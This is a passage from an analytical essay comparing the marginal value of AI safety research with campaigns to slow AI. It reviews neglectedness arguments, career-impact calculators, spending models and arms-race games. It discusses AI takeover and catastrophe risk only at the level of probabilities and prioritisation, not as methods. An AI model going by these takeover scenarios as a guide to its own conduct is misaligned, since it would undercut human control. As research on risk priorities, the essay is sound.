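*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes a more general objection, that diminishing returns don't guarantee that extra money does more good in neglected causes, because other funders don't choose causes at random. Suppose they spend $100 million on one problem and $1 million on another because the same percentage increase in funding does 100 times as much good on the first. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar then does as much good on either problem, despite the hundredfold difference in neglectedness.

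The objection works if other funders care about the same things as you and judge them well. 80,000 Hours replies that society is far from efficient at doing good. Karnofsky had some direct evidence for AI safety. In early 2016 his team asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers and had 25, making a special effort to find sceptics. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers didn't seem to have spent much time on the question. That looks like inattention rather than considered rejection, although a few prominent researchers whom the team expected to be sceptical declined to talk.

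Slowing AI is a harder case. The few people who had considered it by then, including Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky, had mostly given reasons not to pursue it. Its neglect was more deliberate, so it was a weaker sign of a missed opportunity, at least to anyone who trusted their judgement.

### Too few people to get started

Under the 1/x rule, the first person to work on a problem is the most valuable. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) came to doubt this after looking at obscure animal welfare issues such as fish used for bait. Whoever starts on such a problem has to build knowledge from scratch, set up an organisation where everyone is a beginner, and persuade supporters to care about something they have never heard of.

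In an interview that saulius quotes, Will MacAskill said he thought returns follow an S-curve, rising at first and falling later. If nobody had ever discussed AI risk, he said, people who suddenly noticed it would have no idea what to do. By 2020 the movement was already past that stage with AI, which he gave as one reason to favour it over other problems that might be just as important. Caspar Oesterheld similarly guessed that the first $10,000 spent on most causes goes into setting priorities, organising, and projects that later turn out to be poor choices.

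A minimum size can also follow from the problem itself. If part of a task takes a known 1,000 units of effort and the rest is of unknown difficulty, the chance of success is zero until total effort passes 1,000. Cotton-Barratt listed this among the cases where his approximation fails.

80,000 Hours suspects that increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems, and thinks the information gained from early work may offset them. saulius also considered set-up costs a minor argument, and thought the value of such information could outweigh them. Coefficient Giving has noticed over the last decade that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can have an especially large effect, although it is not an impartial judge of its own grants.

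One commenter on the post sensibly suggested asking what the amount you are actually prepared to invest would achieve, rather than what one more dollar would. One researcher might get nowhere on a new problem where five could make progress. Early campaigners for slowing AI would likewise have had to do all the set-up work that safety researchers had already done by 2016, so the tenfold advantage of slowing AI was probably worth less than the score suggests.

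### Effort still to come

Neglectedness usually refers to effort today, but a safety researcher's value depends on how much work everyone will have done by the time AGI arrives. Cotton-Barratt's quick rule for the value of a dollar doesn't capture this, because it is based on the benefit of solving a problem a year earlier. An AI safety solution is worth a great deal if it arrives any time before AGI, and perhaps nothing afterwards.

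If a field starts with 10 researchers and grows at a constant percentage rate to 1,100 over the 20 years before AGI, it does about 4,600 researcher-years of work in that time. Someone who looked at the 10 researchers and assumed no growth would have expected 200. With logarithmic returns, an extra researcher-year is worth about 1/23 as much as that person would think. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this problem but has no general solution, beyond suggesting that people consider future resources as well as current ones.

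One good reply is that early researchers help create the later field, and an early researcher-year that brought in another 22 would make up for the whole loss. Another is that Cotton-Barratt assumed for simplicity that other funders don't respond to what you do, but noted that your work might attract or displace them.

The date of AGI is also uncertain, and early work matters most if the date is near. If AGI came after five years, the same growing field would have done only about 95 researcher-years of work, and an extra researcher-year would be worth almost 50 times as much as in the 20-year case. Someone who gave the five-year case a 5% chance and the 20-year case 95% should still expect about 70% of the value of their work to come from the five-year case.

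### Three factors or one?

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, noted that the formal definitions make the product of the three factors equal to expected value, but that the factors then lose their usefulness as a rule of thumb. He doubted that people use the factors as formally defined. To score solvability, you have to know how much of the problem a doubling of effort would solve. Once you know that, along with the value of a solution and the size of the field, you have already estimated what extra effort achieves, so the framework has saved you no work.

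He also separated three meanings of neglectedness: that extra resources would fund more promising work, that you care about the problem more than society does, or that few people and dollars are going into it. Only the first bears directly on what your money will achieve. People mostly use the other two because they are easier to measure, but to infer the first from them, you need to know the scale and shape of the returns curve, which can differ between causes.

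You can estimate marginal returns directly, without counting the people already working on a problem, as the 2011 workshop did. Such an estimate doesn't have to assume that returns diminish, but it can be badly wrong, as the workshop's was. People often find it easier to guess how bad a problem is, how many people work on it and what doubling that number would do than to guess the effect of $1,000, and they can check each guess separately.

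The informal version is weak in a different way because its factors overlap. Someone might call a field tractable because nobody has solved the easy problems yet, then credit it again for being neglected. Oesterheld warned against this double counting.

The answer also depends on where you draw the boundary of a problem. 80,000 Hours admits that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by redefining it. In 2016 slowing AI had almost nobody working on it if it counted as a separate problem, but it was as crowded as the rest of the field if it counted as part of AI risk. To guard against this, 80,000 Hours uses the same boundary for scale as for neglectedness. A donor who counts only the people campaigning for a slowdown must then also limit the problem's scale to the share of the risk that a slowdown would remove,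 and in 2016 nobody had estimated that share.

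## What do the models say one more safety researcher is worth?

In published models, the chance that one more safety researcher prevents an AI catastrophe ranges from about 1 in 36 million to 1 in 20,000. Most of that range comes from different guesses about the size of the risk and the share of all safety work one person will do. Hardly any of the models compare that person with someone working to slow AI.

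### Early AGI or late AGI

The earliest model is about how to divide effort inside the safety field. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked whether people should prepare for AGI arriving within 20 years or for AGI 20 to 70 years away. If AGI is close, researchers should look for solutions now, even if they have to guess what the first AGI will look like. If it is decades off, recruiting future researchers may do more. He valued work on either case as:

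value of one more unit of work = chance of facing the problem × chance that the unit solves it

With logarithmic returns, the chance that the unit solves the problem is proportional to n/r. Here n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is all the work that anyone will have done on the problem by the time AGI arrives. With p as the chance of facing the problem, the value of early-AGI work divided by the value of late-AGI work is:

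(p early ÷ p late) × (n early ÷ n late) × (r late ÷ r early)

Eight researchers at FHI estimated the probability ratio after a discussion. Their median was 0.22, meaning AGI was about a fifth as likely in the first 20 years as in the 50 years after that. Five people guessed the other ratios without discussing them. The median for relevance was 1.5, because people can see more clearly what would help with a nearby problem. The median for total work was 10, because a distant AGI leaves more years, and probably a richer world, in which to prepare. The product of the three medians is 3.3, so extra work for early AGI came out about three times as valuable as extra work for later AGI, even though early AGI looked much less likely.

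That result assumes that today's work has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which each field grows exponentially, driven by the work and attention it has already received. Raising the total so far by 1% then leaves it 1% higher permanently, so the date of AGI no longer affects the calculation. The calculation depends instead on the percentage that one unit adds to past work. The median guess was that late AGI had received three times as much work as early AGI, so a unit adds three times as large a percentage to the early problem. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, which makes work for late AGI about 50% more valuable than work for early AGI.

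Cotton-Barratt thought both extremes were unrealistic and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He leaned weakly towards more work on early AGI, partly because he suspected that people avoid it, since few want to spend twenty years on something that will very likely look like a waste of time afterwards.

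The guesses ranged from 1.4 to 30 for total work and from 0.5 to 3 for relevance. If you combine the lowest guess for every ratio, early work is worth about an eighth as much as late work, and if you combine the highest, it is worth about 150 times as much. Switching from one person's guesses to another's could reverse the answer, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* lists a $119,670 grant for a follow-up project under him. Its plan was to estimate the inputs properly, for instance by checking how well people had predicted in the past which preparations would help with a coming problem.

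### Three guesses and a benchmark

Cotton-Barratt and a colleague also turned the method into an interactive tool on the website of the Global Priorities Project, a research group to which he belonged. It answers a more personal question, the probability that joining the safety field would actually avert an existential catastrophe. The user supplies the total risk from advanced AI, bearing in mind all the safety work that people will do, and the size of the safety community by the time risky systems arrive. The last input is the share of the bad outcomes that a community twice as large would avert. With logarithmic returns, the three combine as:

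chance that one more person averts catastrophe = (risk × share averted by doubling) ÷ (size of field × ln 2)

Suppose the risk is 10%, the field will have 1,000 people, and doubling the field would avert a tenth of the bad outcomes. Doubling then reduces the risk by one percentage point. With logarithmic returns, the next person reduces it by 0.01 ÷ (1,000 × ln 2), or about 14 in a million.

The authors called the method crude. They admitted that some inputs are hard to pin down, but found them easier to think about than the final probability, and they expected the answers to be correct to within a few orders of magnitude. One reader replied that they were now confused about two quantities instead of one. Another pointed out that early work is probably worth more per person, since some research steps must be done in sequence. The authors agreed that the tool leaves out this effect and early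 researchers' influence on the direction of a field, but guessed that the error was smaller than a factor of ten.

To show how large an estimate has to be, they compared it with one in ten billion. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future. Someone whose estimate is much lower than one in ten billion probably has better ways to use their share of that influence. This test is very easy to pass. In the example, the career would fail only if the risk from AI were below one in a million. The benchmark also represents an equal share of humanity's influence, but a graduate who could become a safety researcher usually has other options far above that, which may include working to slow AI.

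### Dividing by the headcount

In the example, doubling the field from 1,000 to 2,000 people gives an average of 10 in a million per recruit, but the first recruit contributes about 14 in a million and the last about 7. The most common error in estimates of this kind is to treat the average as the value of the next person.

People usually make this error by guessing what the whole field achieves and dividing by the number of people in it. For some of its cases, a 2022 forum post on the value of safety careers assumed a 10% chance that the field would avert disaster, then divided that by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that a field of 500 probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, so the next person adds less than the average one. The writer then added a correction based on how much the field would lose if it were half its size.

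The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* illustrates how large the error can be. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The post assumes that 350 people work on AI safety and that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. If returns are logarithmic, one more career averts 49 microdooms. A separate calculation assumes that the 350 people already cut the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each.

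These two results describe nearly the same field. On the logarithmic curve, 350 people achieve a reduction of about 10.2 percentage points, almost exactly what the other calculation assumes. The sixfold gap between 286 and 49 is therefore the difference between the average person and the next one. In general, if N people achieve a total of k × ln N, then:

average per person = k × ln N ÷ N

value of the next person = k ÷ N

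Dividing the field's total value by its headcount, N, overstates the next person's value by a factor of ln N. That factor is 2.3 for a field of ten, 5.9 for 350 and 7 for 1,100, so the error grows with the field. It depends on the assumption that a single person achieves nothing. If returns are still rising, as they may have been in the early 2010s, the average can understate the next person's value.

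The value of one more researcher also depends on their talent. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that 10% of the people account for 90% of the impact. Under that assumption, the mean is 286 microdooms averted per person, but the median is 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile averts only 269. Newcomers who don't know how able they are can reasonably expect the mean for newcomers. Those with good evidence that they are typical should expect about a ninth of that, before any correction for diminishing returns.

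The average is useful for deciding whether the whole field should exist or whether past spending was worthwhile. It also equals the marginal figure when returns are constant. In the post's linear version, growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people removes 10 percentage points of risk, and each recruit averts 10 microdooms.

### Careers as probabilities and as dollars

Another online calculator, described in *The impact you might have working on AI safety*, treats safety as a race between two dates. One is when AGI arrives and the other is when someone solves alignment. If AGI comes first, it kills everyone with a probability that the user chooses. A person's work makes alignment research go faster for as long as their career lasts, by a factor s:

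s = f × g

Here f is the fraction of alignment progress that comes from the person's organisation, and g is how much the person speeds up that organisation. If an organisation does 5% of the work and someone makes it 2% faster, the whole field moves 0.1% faster. Over 30 years, that brings the solution forward by about 11 days. The post's rough inputs give a 13% chance of doom and a 3 in 100,000 chance that one lifetime at a medium-sized organisation prevents it. That is 30 microdooms, close to the 49 above, although the post's author claimed no well-informed opinion about the inputs.

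A much lower figure comes from Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania deciding on a career, set out to find a floor by choosing sceptical inputs:

- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
- Each doubling of all the safety research ever done cuts that risk by 5%.
- A graduate starting in 2029 has 3.6 working years before AGI, and new researchers produce only 30% to 80% as much as the average one.
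- That makes 1.7 researcher-years out of about 15,000 in total, of which 30% would not have happened without this person.
- About 90 billion present and future people are at stake, after allowing for other ways that humanity could die out.

Hazem estimates that one more safety researcher does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities, or $13.6 million over the short career. Hazem counts a GiveWell donation at 74% of its face value, because AGI might soon save the same children anyway or kill them. If the risk of extinction by 2100 is 0.38%, as a panel of skilled forecasters estimated, the figure falls to $2.5 million a year. A more pessimistic guess about tractability lowers it to $1 million. That last drop is more consistent with a starting value of 7% per doubling, which Hazem mentions in a reply to a comment, than with the 5% in the post.

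In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group Hazem had cited as the source of the 0.75%, pointed out that the group's real estimate was 25%. Using 25% and changing nothing else multiplies the result by 33, to about $170 million a year. Hazem couldn't say where the wrong number came from, suspected that other figures were wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

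Some commenters questioned whether more safety research reduces risk at all. Yudkowsky argued that the hard part is making the effect positive, since useless work distracts people and exaggerated results feed false hope. Michael Dickens thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise. Hazem replied by suggesting a 90% chance that each doubling cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. That lowers the expected benefit from 10% to 8% per doubling, so doubts of this size hardly matter. But at a 50% chance of harm, the expected benefit is zero whatever the other inputs are.

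### Where the estimates part

The table converts the career estimates into chances in a million. The figures for Hazem come from dividing the published $13.6 million by the cost of saving a life and then by the 90 billion people at stake.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Chance in a million that one career averts catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example for the 2015 tool | 10% risk, 1,000 people | 14 |
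| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, logarithmic | 20 points of avoidable risk, 350 people | 49 |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, linear | 10 points removed by growing from 350 to 10,000 people | 10 |
| *The impact you might have working on AI safety* | 13% chance of doom, lifetime career | 30 |
| Hazem, as published | 0.75% risk | 0.03 |
| Hazem, with the 25% risk | 25% risk | 0.9 |

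After the correction, the logarithmic estimate is still more than 50 times as high as Hazem's, even though the two imply similar benefits from doubling the field. One implies that doubling it removes 1.2 percentage points of risk, and the other implies 1.25 to 1.75. They differ in how much of the total effort one person supplies. A recruit supplies one part in 350 in the microdooms calculation and about one in 29,000 in Hazem's (30% of 1.7 researcher-years, out of 15,000).

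Hazem's denominator is better because it counts all the work done before AGI, not just today's headcount. The 30% for replaceability is a judgement call. Hazem found no measurement of it and doubted that anyone could make one.

Nobody has measured how much a doubling of research helps, either. The calculators use values from 3% to 10%, mostly because someone suggested 5–10% in a forum comment. The true value could be close to zero if today's research is irrelevant to the systems that matter. Their assumed risk of catastrophe varies even more, from 0.38% to 25%, though a higher risk strengthens the case for both research and slowing AI.

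### Budgets instead of careers

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, models money rather than people. A single funder with $4 billion decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence, and how much to invest. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models. Influence is control over how others develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-curve.

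Under the model's best schedules, funders spent between 5% and 35% of their money a year in the 2020s, while actual AI safety funders were spending at most 3%. The highest rate was for a world where AGI is likely around 2030 and safety is hard. Spending was split roughly equally between research and influence. In the model, a funder who recognised that AGI was close and could spend 10% of the money in a final six months did 36% better than one without any warning.

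In the model, the full $4 billion gives a 31.7% chance of success, and 10% more money raises it to 33.2%. The extra $400 million adds 1.5 percentage points, or about 37 in a million per million dollars. The average over the whole $4 billion is about 72 in a million per million dollars, so dividing the total effect by the total budget overstates the effect of the next dollar by a factor of about two.

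The same results don't fit logarithmic returns well, because each tenfold increase in money adds a very different amount to the chance of success. Going from $40 million to $400 million adds about 5 percentage points, going to $4 billion adds another 22, and another tenfold increase adds 35. A dollar still does less good in a larger budget, but the drop is much gentler than the 1/x rule predicts. This weakens the argument that the next dollar is very valuable because the field is small. The S-curve is an assumption, though, and Cook and Corlouer stress that their inputs are guesses and that their model handles other people's research poorly.

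Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk arises within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% is justified even without counting the benefits to future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls current underinvestment in safety "colossal".

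These models strongly support the view that total spending is too low. They are much weaker evidence of what the next researcher would achieve, because they have to assume how well the spending works, as Jones makes explicit.

### The same researcher at different dates

Cotton-Barratt's question about early and late AGI came back in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). It compares worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The first two dates fall within what Cotton-Barratt counted as early. People often say that the nearest date deserves the most effort because it is the most neglected. Forethought adds another factor, which is how good the future would be if AI did not take over:

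value of cutting takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of a future without takeover

Two people estimated the value of that future by multiplying the chances of avoiding several disasters, such as a tiny group seizing power, a war, or a hasty commitment to bad values. Both put it highest for 2035, at 30–50% more than for 2027. Very fast progress makes a seizure of power more likely, and both estimators marked 2045 down because China is more likely to lead by then. The published gap between 2035 and 2045 is 55–90%, but one estimator's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the note's 0.14. Correcting this makes the gap about 60–75%.

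A person should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk there by 30–50% more than in 2035, leaving aside how likely each date is. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet that condition. Funders probably don't, since there is little time to train people or set up organisations before 2027, and later they may be able to pay for AI researchers in bulk. On this view, converting between researchers and money at a fixed salary, as most of the calculators' users would, misses an important difference. Forethought describes the work as a rough note, and its estimators thought they might reach a different ranking on another day.

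### Slowing AI as the alternative

The career calculators compare safety research with other uses of a career, but never with campaigning for a slowdown. Hazem compares it with starting a company and giving the profits to GiveWell's charities. The microdooms post also converts its results into GiveWell donations, and the 2015 tool uses an equal share of humanity's influence as its baseline.

*The impact you might have working on AI safety* models a race between the date of AGI and the date of a solution, and it could include slowing AI with almost no change. Its equations already let a person's work shift either date, so a negative shift to the speed of AGI would represent a campaigner. Only the order of the two dates matters, so bringing the solution forward by 11 days is worth as much as delaying AGI by 11 days, provided that both dates fall after the person's career. An average researcher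 among 1,100, with three years to go, brings the solution forward by 3/1,100 of a year, or about one day. Counting researcher-years gives the same break-even delay.

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures the benefits of prizes and workshops in quality-adjusted research years, which avoids the need to estimate how much a year of research reduces the risk. The same unit could also measure the benefits of a delay, by counting the research that people would do in the extra time.

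Cook and Corlouer's model takes the date of AGI as an input, so spending on influence can't delay AGI, even though that spending can include passing laws. Forethought does estimate how the value of the future varies with the date of AGI, but its 30–50% higher value for AGI in 2035 than in 2027 doesn't show that a deliberate delay would make the future that much better. If AGI comes late because AI research proved hard, the transition is also likely to be slower and safer, which might not be true if a pause caused the delay.

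*The Economics of p(doom)* models a complete stop to AI development, but not a slowdown. Under its baseline assumptions, society should develop transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction at takeover is below 0.28%. It then estimates the value of safety separately, assuming that nobody can halt development, so it doesn't compare an extra dollar spent on safety with an extra dollar spent on slowing AI.

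*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes the fullest comparison, treating computing power as the scarce resource. In its model, an AI lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. With that split, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. A regulator who wants more safety research can take computing power from customers, or take it from capability research and so slow frontier progress.

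Moving a tenth of the lab's computing power from capability research to safety would triple safety's share. Because the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its computing power, the 18 months would stretch to only a little over 19. The delay gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. It also prolongs the period when the lab is running dangerous models, which adds some risk, and makes customers wait longer for the finished system.

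Whether it is better to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends on how much of the lab's total customers could use once capability research is over. If they could use more than about 63.5%, finishing sooner is valuable to them, and they should give up some service now. If they could use less, it is better to slow capability research. Taking computing power from customers alone, with a loss of service worth about two months, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Rules that also slow capability research lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

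That makes slowing look nearly worthless, but the result depends on the assumed starting shares. One leading lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If most of that is capability research, each cut causes less delay, and Gan finds that slowing is the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it frees. A larger budget for lost service also shifts the balance towards slowing, because customers who have already given up a lot of service value each further unit more.

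The 75% and 25% are assumptions taken from a scenario. The model includes only a regulator who orders the transfer, so it can't be used to estimate the value of one researcher or campaigner.

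## How much is a slowdown worth, and is one feasible?

Measured in researcher-years, a day of delay today is worth about one extra safety researcher. That figure is too low if safety research is serial, because extra people can't replace the time needed to do steps in sequence. It is less clear whether a slowdown is feasible. Few people who worried about AI took the idea seriously before 2022, and the measures AI companies have adopted since then have delayed AI progress by days or weeks.

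### Time against staff

In June 2013 Yudkowsky asked, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI is Friendly AI), whether slow growth might be good news. He thought humanity would most likely fail to make AI safe because the research requires too many insights that build on one another, as in a theory of how an AI can improve itself and still keep its goals. Unfriendly AI looked easier to assemble from many pieces that people can work on at once, and it probably gained more from raw computing power. Growth puts more people and machines to work on both kinds of AI, but it speeds up unfriendly AI more. He wished unfriendly AI were due in 2055 rather than 2035.

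He wanted to know the direction of the effect. He thought campaigning for a recession would have a very small effect and could be risky, and he wasn't proposing that anyone do it.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AGI takes 110,000 researcher-years of work that can be split among any number of people. Making it safe takes 160 researcher-years of work that can also be split, plus eight years of steps that must happen in order. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 40 safety researchers, AGI arrives after 11 years and the safety work finishes after 8 + 160/40 = 12 years, one year too late. The table varies the size of both fields together. Its last column treats the same safety work as 480 researcher-years that can all be split.

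| Capabilities and safety researchers | AGI arrives after | Safety work ends after (eight serial years) | Safety work ends after (all parallel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 20 | 22 years | 16 years | 24 years |
| 10,000 and 40 | 11 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| 20,000 and 80 | 5.5 years | 10 years | 6 years |

Halving both fields lets safety work that is partly serial finish six years early. If the work is all parallel, it finishes late at every field size.

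In the middle row, either a one-year delay to AGI or 14 more people would close the gap. It would take that many people because they shorten only the part of the work that can be shared. If all the work could be done in parallel, four more people would be enough, which is about what the break-even delay gives for a field of 40 with 11 years to go. If AGI were only eight years away, no amount of hiring would close the gap, but a long enough delay still would.

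### Is safety research really more serial?

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, accepted Yudkowsky's other premises and concluded that economic growth should help. She argued that if the population stays the same, growth is like slowing time down, because each person gets more done in a lifetime. Self-driving cars, or better lids for coffee cups, leave people more hours for thinking. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided up, and fewer newcomers have to start from scratch.

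Her reply assumes that growth doesn't much change the number of AI researchers. By the round figures used earlier, that number has risen about tenfold since the early 2010s, which seems to fit Yudkowsky's view better. But investors' interest in AI explains more of the rise than general prosperity does.

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, attacked the size of the effect. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, he said the story needed five things to be true:

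- The future depends above all on whether AI turns out friendly.
- This will happen quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
- What makes that theory harder than ordinary AI work is its serial depth.
- An extra 1% of economic activity this year noticeably changes how parallel the relevant work is.

He didn't see how anyone could give any of these more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance of all five together at less than 1%. He guessed that even if the story held, a year of 1% higher output would make the future only 0.002% worse. That puts the expected harm at 0.00002%, and he thought the effect of growth on the risk of war alone was several orders of magnitude larger.

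Yudkowsky answered that you can make anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even a moon landing that has already happened. He merged the two claims about theory into one and gave it odds of between 2:1 and 4:1. He gave the claim about friendliness 5:1 or 10:1 and the one about growth at least 10:1, and thought the timing didn't matter. With 10:1 for growth, his odds imply a combined probability of between 50% and 66%. He was also arguing only about the direction of the effect, so a tiny number didn't trouble him.

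Most of Christiano's case doesn't carry over to a deliberate slowdown of AI. He was right that economic growth changes a great deal besides AI, including education, governance and the chance of war, but a limit on AI training leaves most of that alone. His doubt about the serial premise, that safety research is harder to do in parallel, does carry over. He compared safety research to understanding a dam before you build it. Nobody thinks that adding people to a dam project makes the team less likely to understand the dam in time because someone might stumble on an ad hoc way to build it. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he appears to have rejected the serial premise.

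Other readers added that peer review and similar institutions already let many people share work that looks sequential. One thought chip-making, which capabilities depend on, was more clearly serial than safety research, because it had been well funded for so long that more money could speed it up only slightly.

Much of today's safety work looks like work that people can do in parallel. Commenters on *a note about differential technological development* discussed a "serial time budget" that capabilities research uses up. One reader understood the post to mean that Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which tries to explain how the parts of a language model work together, mostly speeds up parallel research. If most of the field's work is parallel, the multiplier on a year of delay is modest. It is large only if the hardest remaining part is still a chain of ideas that must be worked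 out in order, and people who disagree about that mostly disagree about what it would take to solve the problem.

Another commenter in 2013 gave a reason to want more time that doesn't depend on the serial premise. Suppose careless AI work will reach its goal after a fixed amount of effort, which would take 100 years at today's rate. If the economy and both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, the window shrinks to about 35 years. The length of the window matters because of what can happen inside it, and the commenter's example was the effective altruism movement, which was growing faster than the economy. That was a good guess, as the safety field has since grown about 110-fold on the round figures used earlier, and a world that reached AGI in 2016 would have missed nearly all of that growth.

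AI systems may soon do much of the safety research themselves. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) expects this to help a lot, since human researchers are scarce and slow, but argues that calendar time remains important: "it still matters how much time they have". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

### A charge of double standards

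Grace opened her December 2022 essay for AI Impacts with a mock conversation. Some people spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike machine, then give up. When someone suggests stopping the dangerous machine instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating many people, and that they may be arrogant but they aren't delusional.

Her strongest view was that people shouldn't hold the two plans to such different standards of ambition. She wrote that people in technical research met huge challenges with enthusiasm, while people in her part of the safety community tended to dismiss slowing AI before thinking about it. She was only tentatively in favor of anyone trying to slow AI in the near term.

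The early texts mostly support her view. Yudkowsky gave reasons for opposing a slowdown in 2008, but nobody then estimated how much delay a campaign might achieve.

Grace argued that valuable technology can be stopped, and listed examples that people had held back for reasons of safety or ethics: nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists working on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) organised a moratorium on their own research, then wrote guidelines that forbade some experiments. Countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive and she knew of no explicit agreement among them to refrain. A man in China who edited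 the genes of babies went to prison.

Economic incentives to develop a technology can also be weaker than people imagine, even when nobody is resisting them. Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

The list is good evidence that a strong economic case doesn't make a technology inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Many of the technologies on it were already regulated or repelled the public, and few had companies investing on anything like the scale of AI today. Human gene editing is the closest comparison, because countries held back separately and gave up a possible advantage. But gene editing would take twenty years to give anyone an advantage, while a better AI model takes weeks. The vaccine case also shows that caution can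 kill people.

Grace thought that people pictured slowing AI as either terrorism or an implausible world government, and so missed what lies between. Her own list included these:

- persuading researchers, funders and chip makers to stop pushing AI forward
- moving money and people from dangerous research to other research
- writing precautions in advance, so that a laboratory knows when it has to pause
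- limiting computing power through rules on production and trade
- publishing less, as Leo Szilárd and other physicists did in the 1940s to keep nuclear results from Germany

She also argued that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it down, because clumsy rules slow things all the time. That is probably true of a field as a whole, but clumsy rules could still slow the wrong people.

She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would get "a decent slow-down", though she said she had little evidence. Something like a test began in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, Demis Hassabis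 of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Several of the ten leaders therefore publicly support a slowdown, but progress has slowed only a little so far.

### Arms races and suicide races

People who say that slowing is hopeless often have an arms race in mind. Grace used a simple game to show that AI may not be one. Two players each decide whether to build, and building costs one unit. If one player builds and the other doesn't, the builder takes ten units from the other. In a second version, building by anyone destroys everything, which costs each player ten. In a third, the destruction happens with a probability of 50%. Your payoff in each version is:

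| | Ordinary arms race | 50% chance that building destroys everything | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

In an ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. If building AI is certain to cause destruction, each does better by not building, again whatever the other does. Grace called this a suicide race. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both stop, and neither has a reason to cheat.

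If extinction is no worse than losing the race, as these payoffs assume, building is best whatever the others do when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and copying the others is best between 45% and 90%. Few people who run AI companies put the risk as high as 45%, so these payoffs favor racing for most of them. If extinction is instead ten times as bad, the 45% threshold falls to about 8% and the 90% threshold doesn't change. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should then race only if the others do.

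Grace acknowledged that she had invented all the numbers. She also built a fuller model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities and some of its safety work helps the other side. In one case, the risk from unsafe AI was only 7%, the rival put everything into capabilities, and half of your safety work carried over to them. Your best strategy in the model was to put everything into safety, even though those conditions seem to favor racing. Making the likely winner half as safe as possible was worth more than a chance of winning unsafely yourself. This is one of the model's many settings, and Grace claimed only that the right speed isn't obvious.

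### The careful slow down first

Grace was partly answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had worried that campaigning would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, leaving reckless ones to develop advanced AI first. Yudkowsky had similarly written that year that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. By his own 2013 argument, though, a year's delay is worth having.

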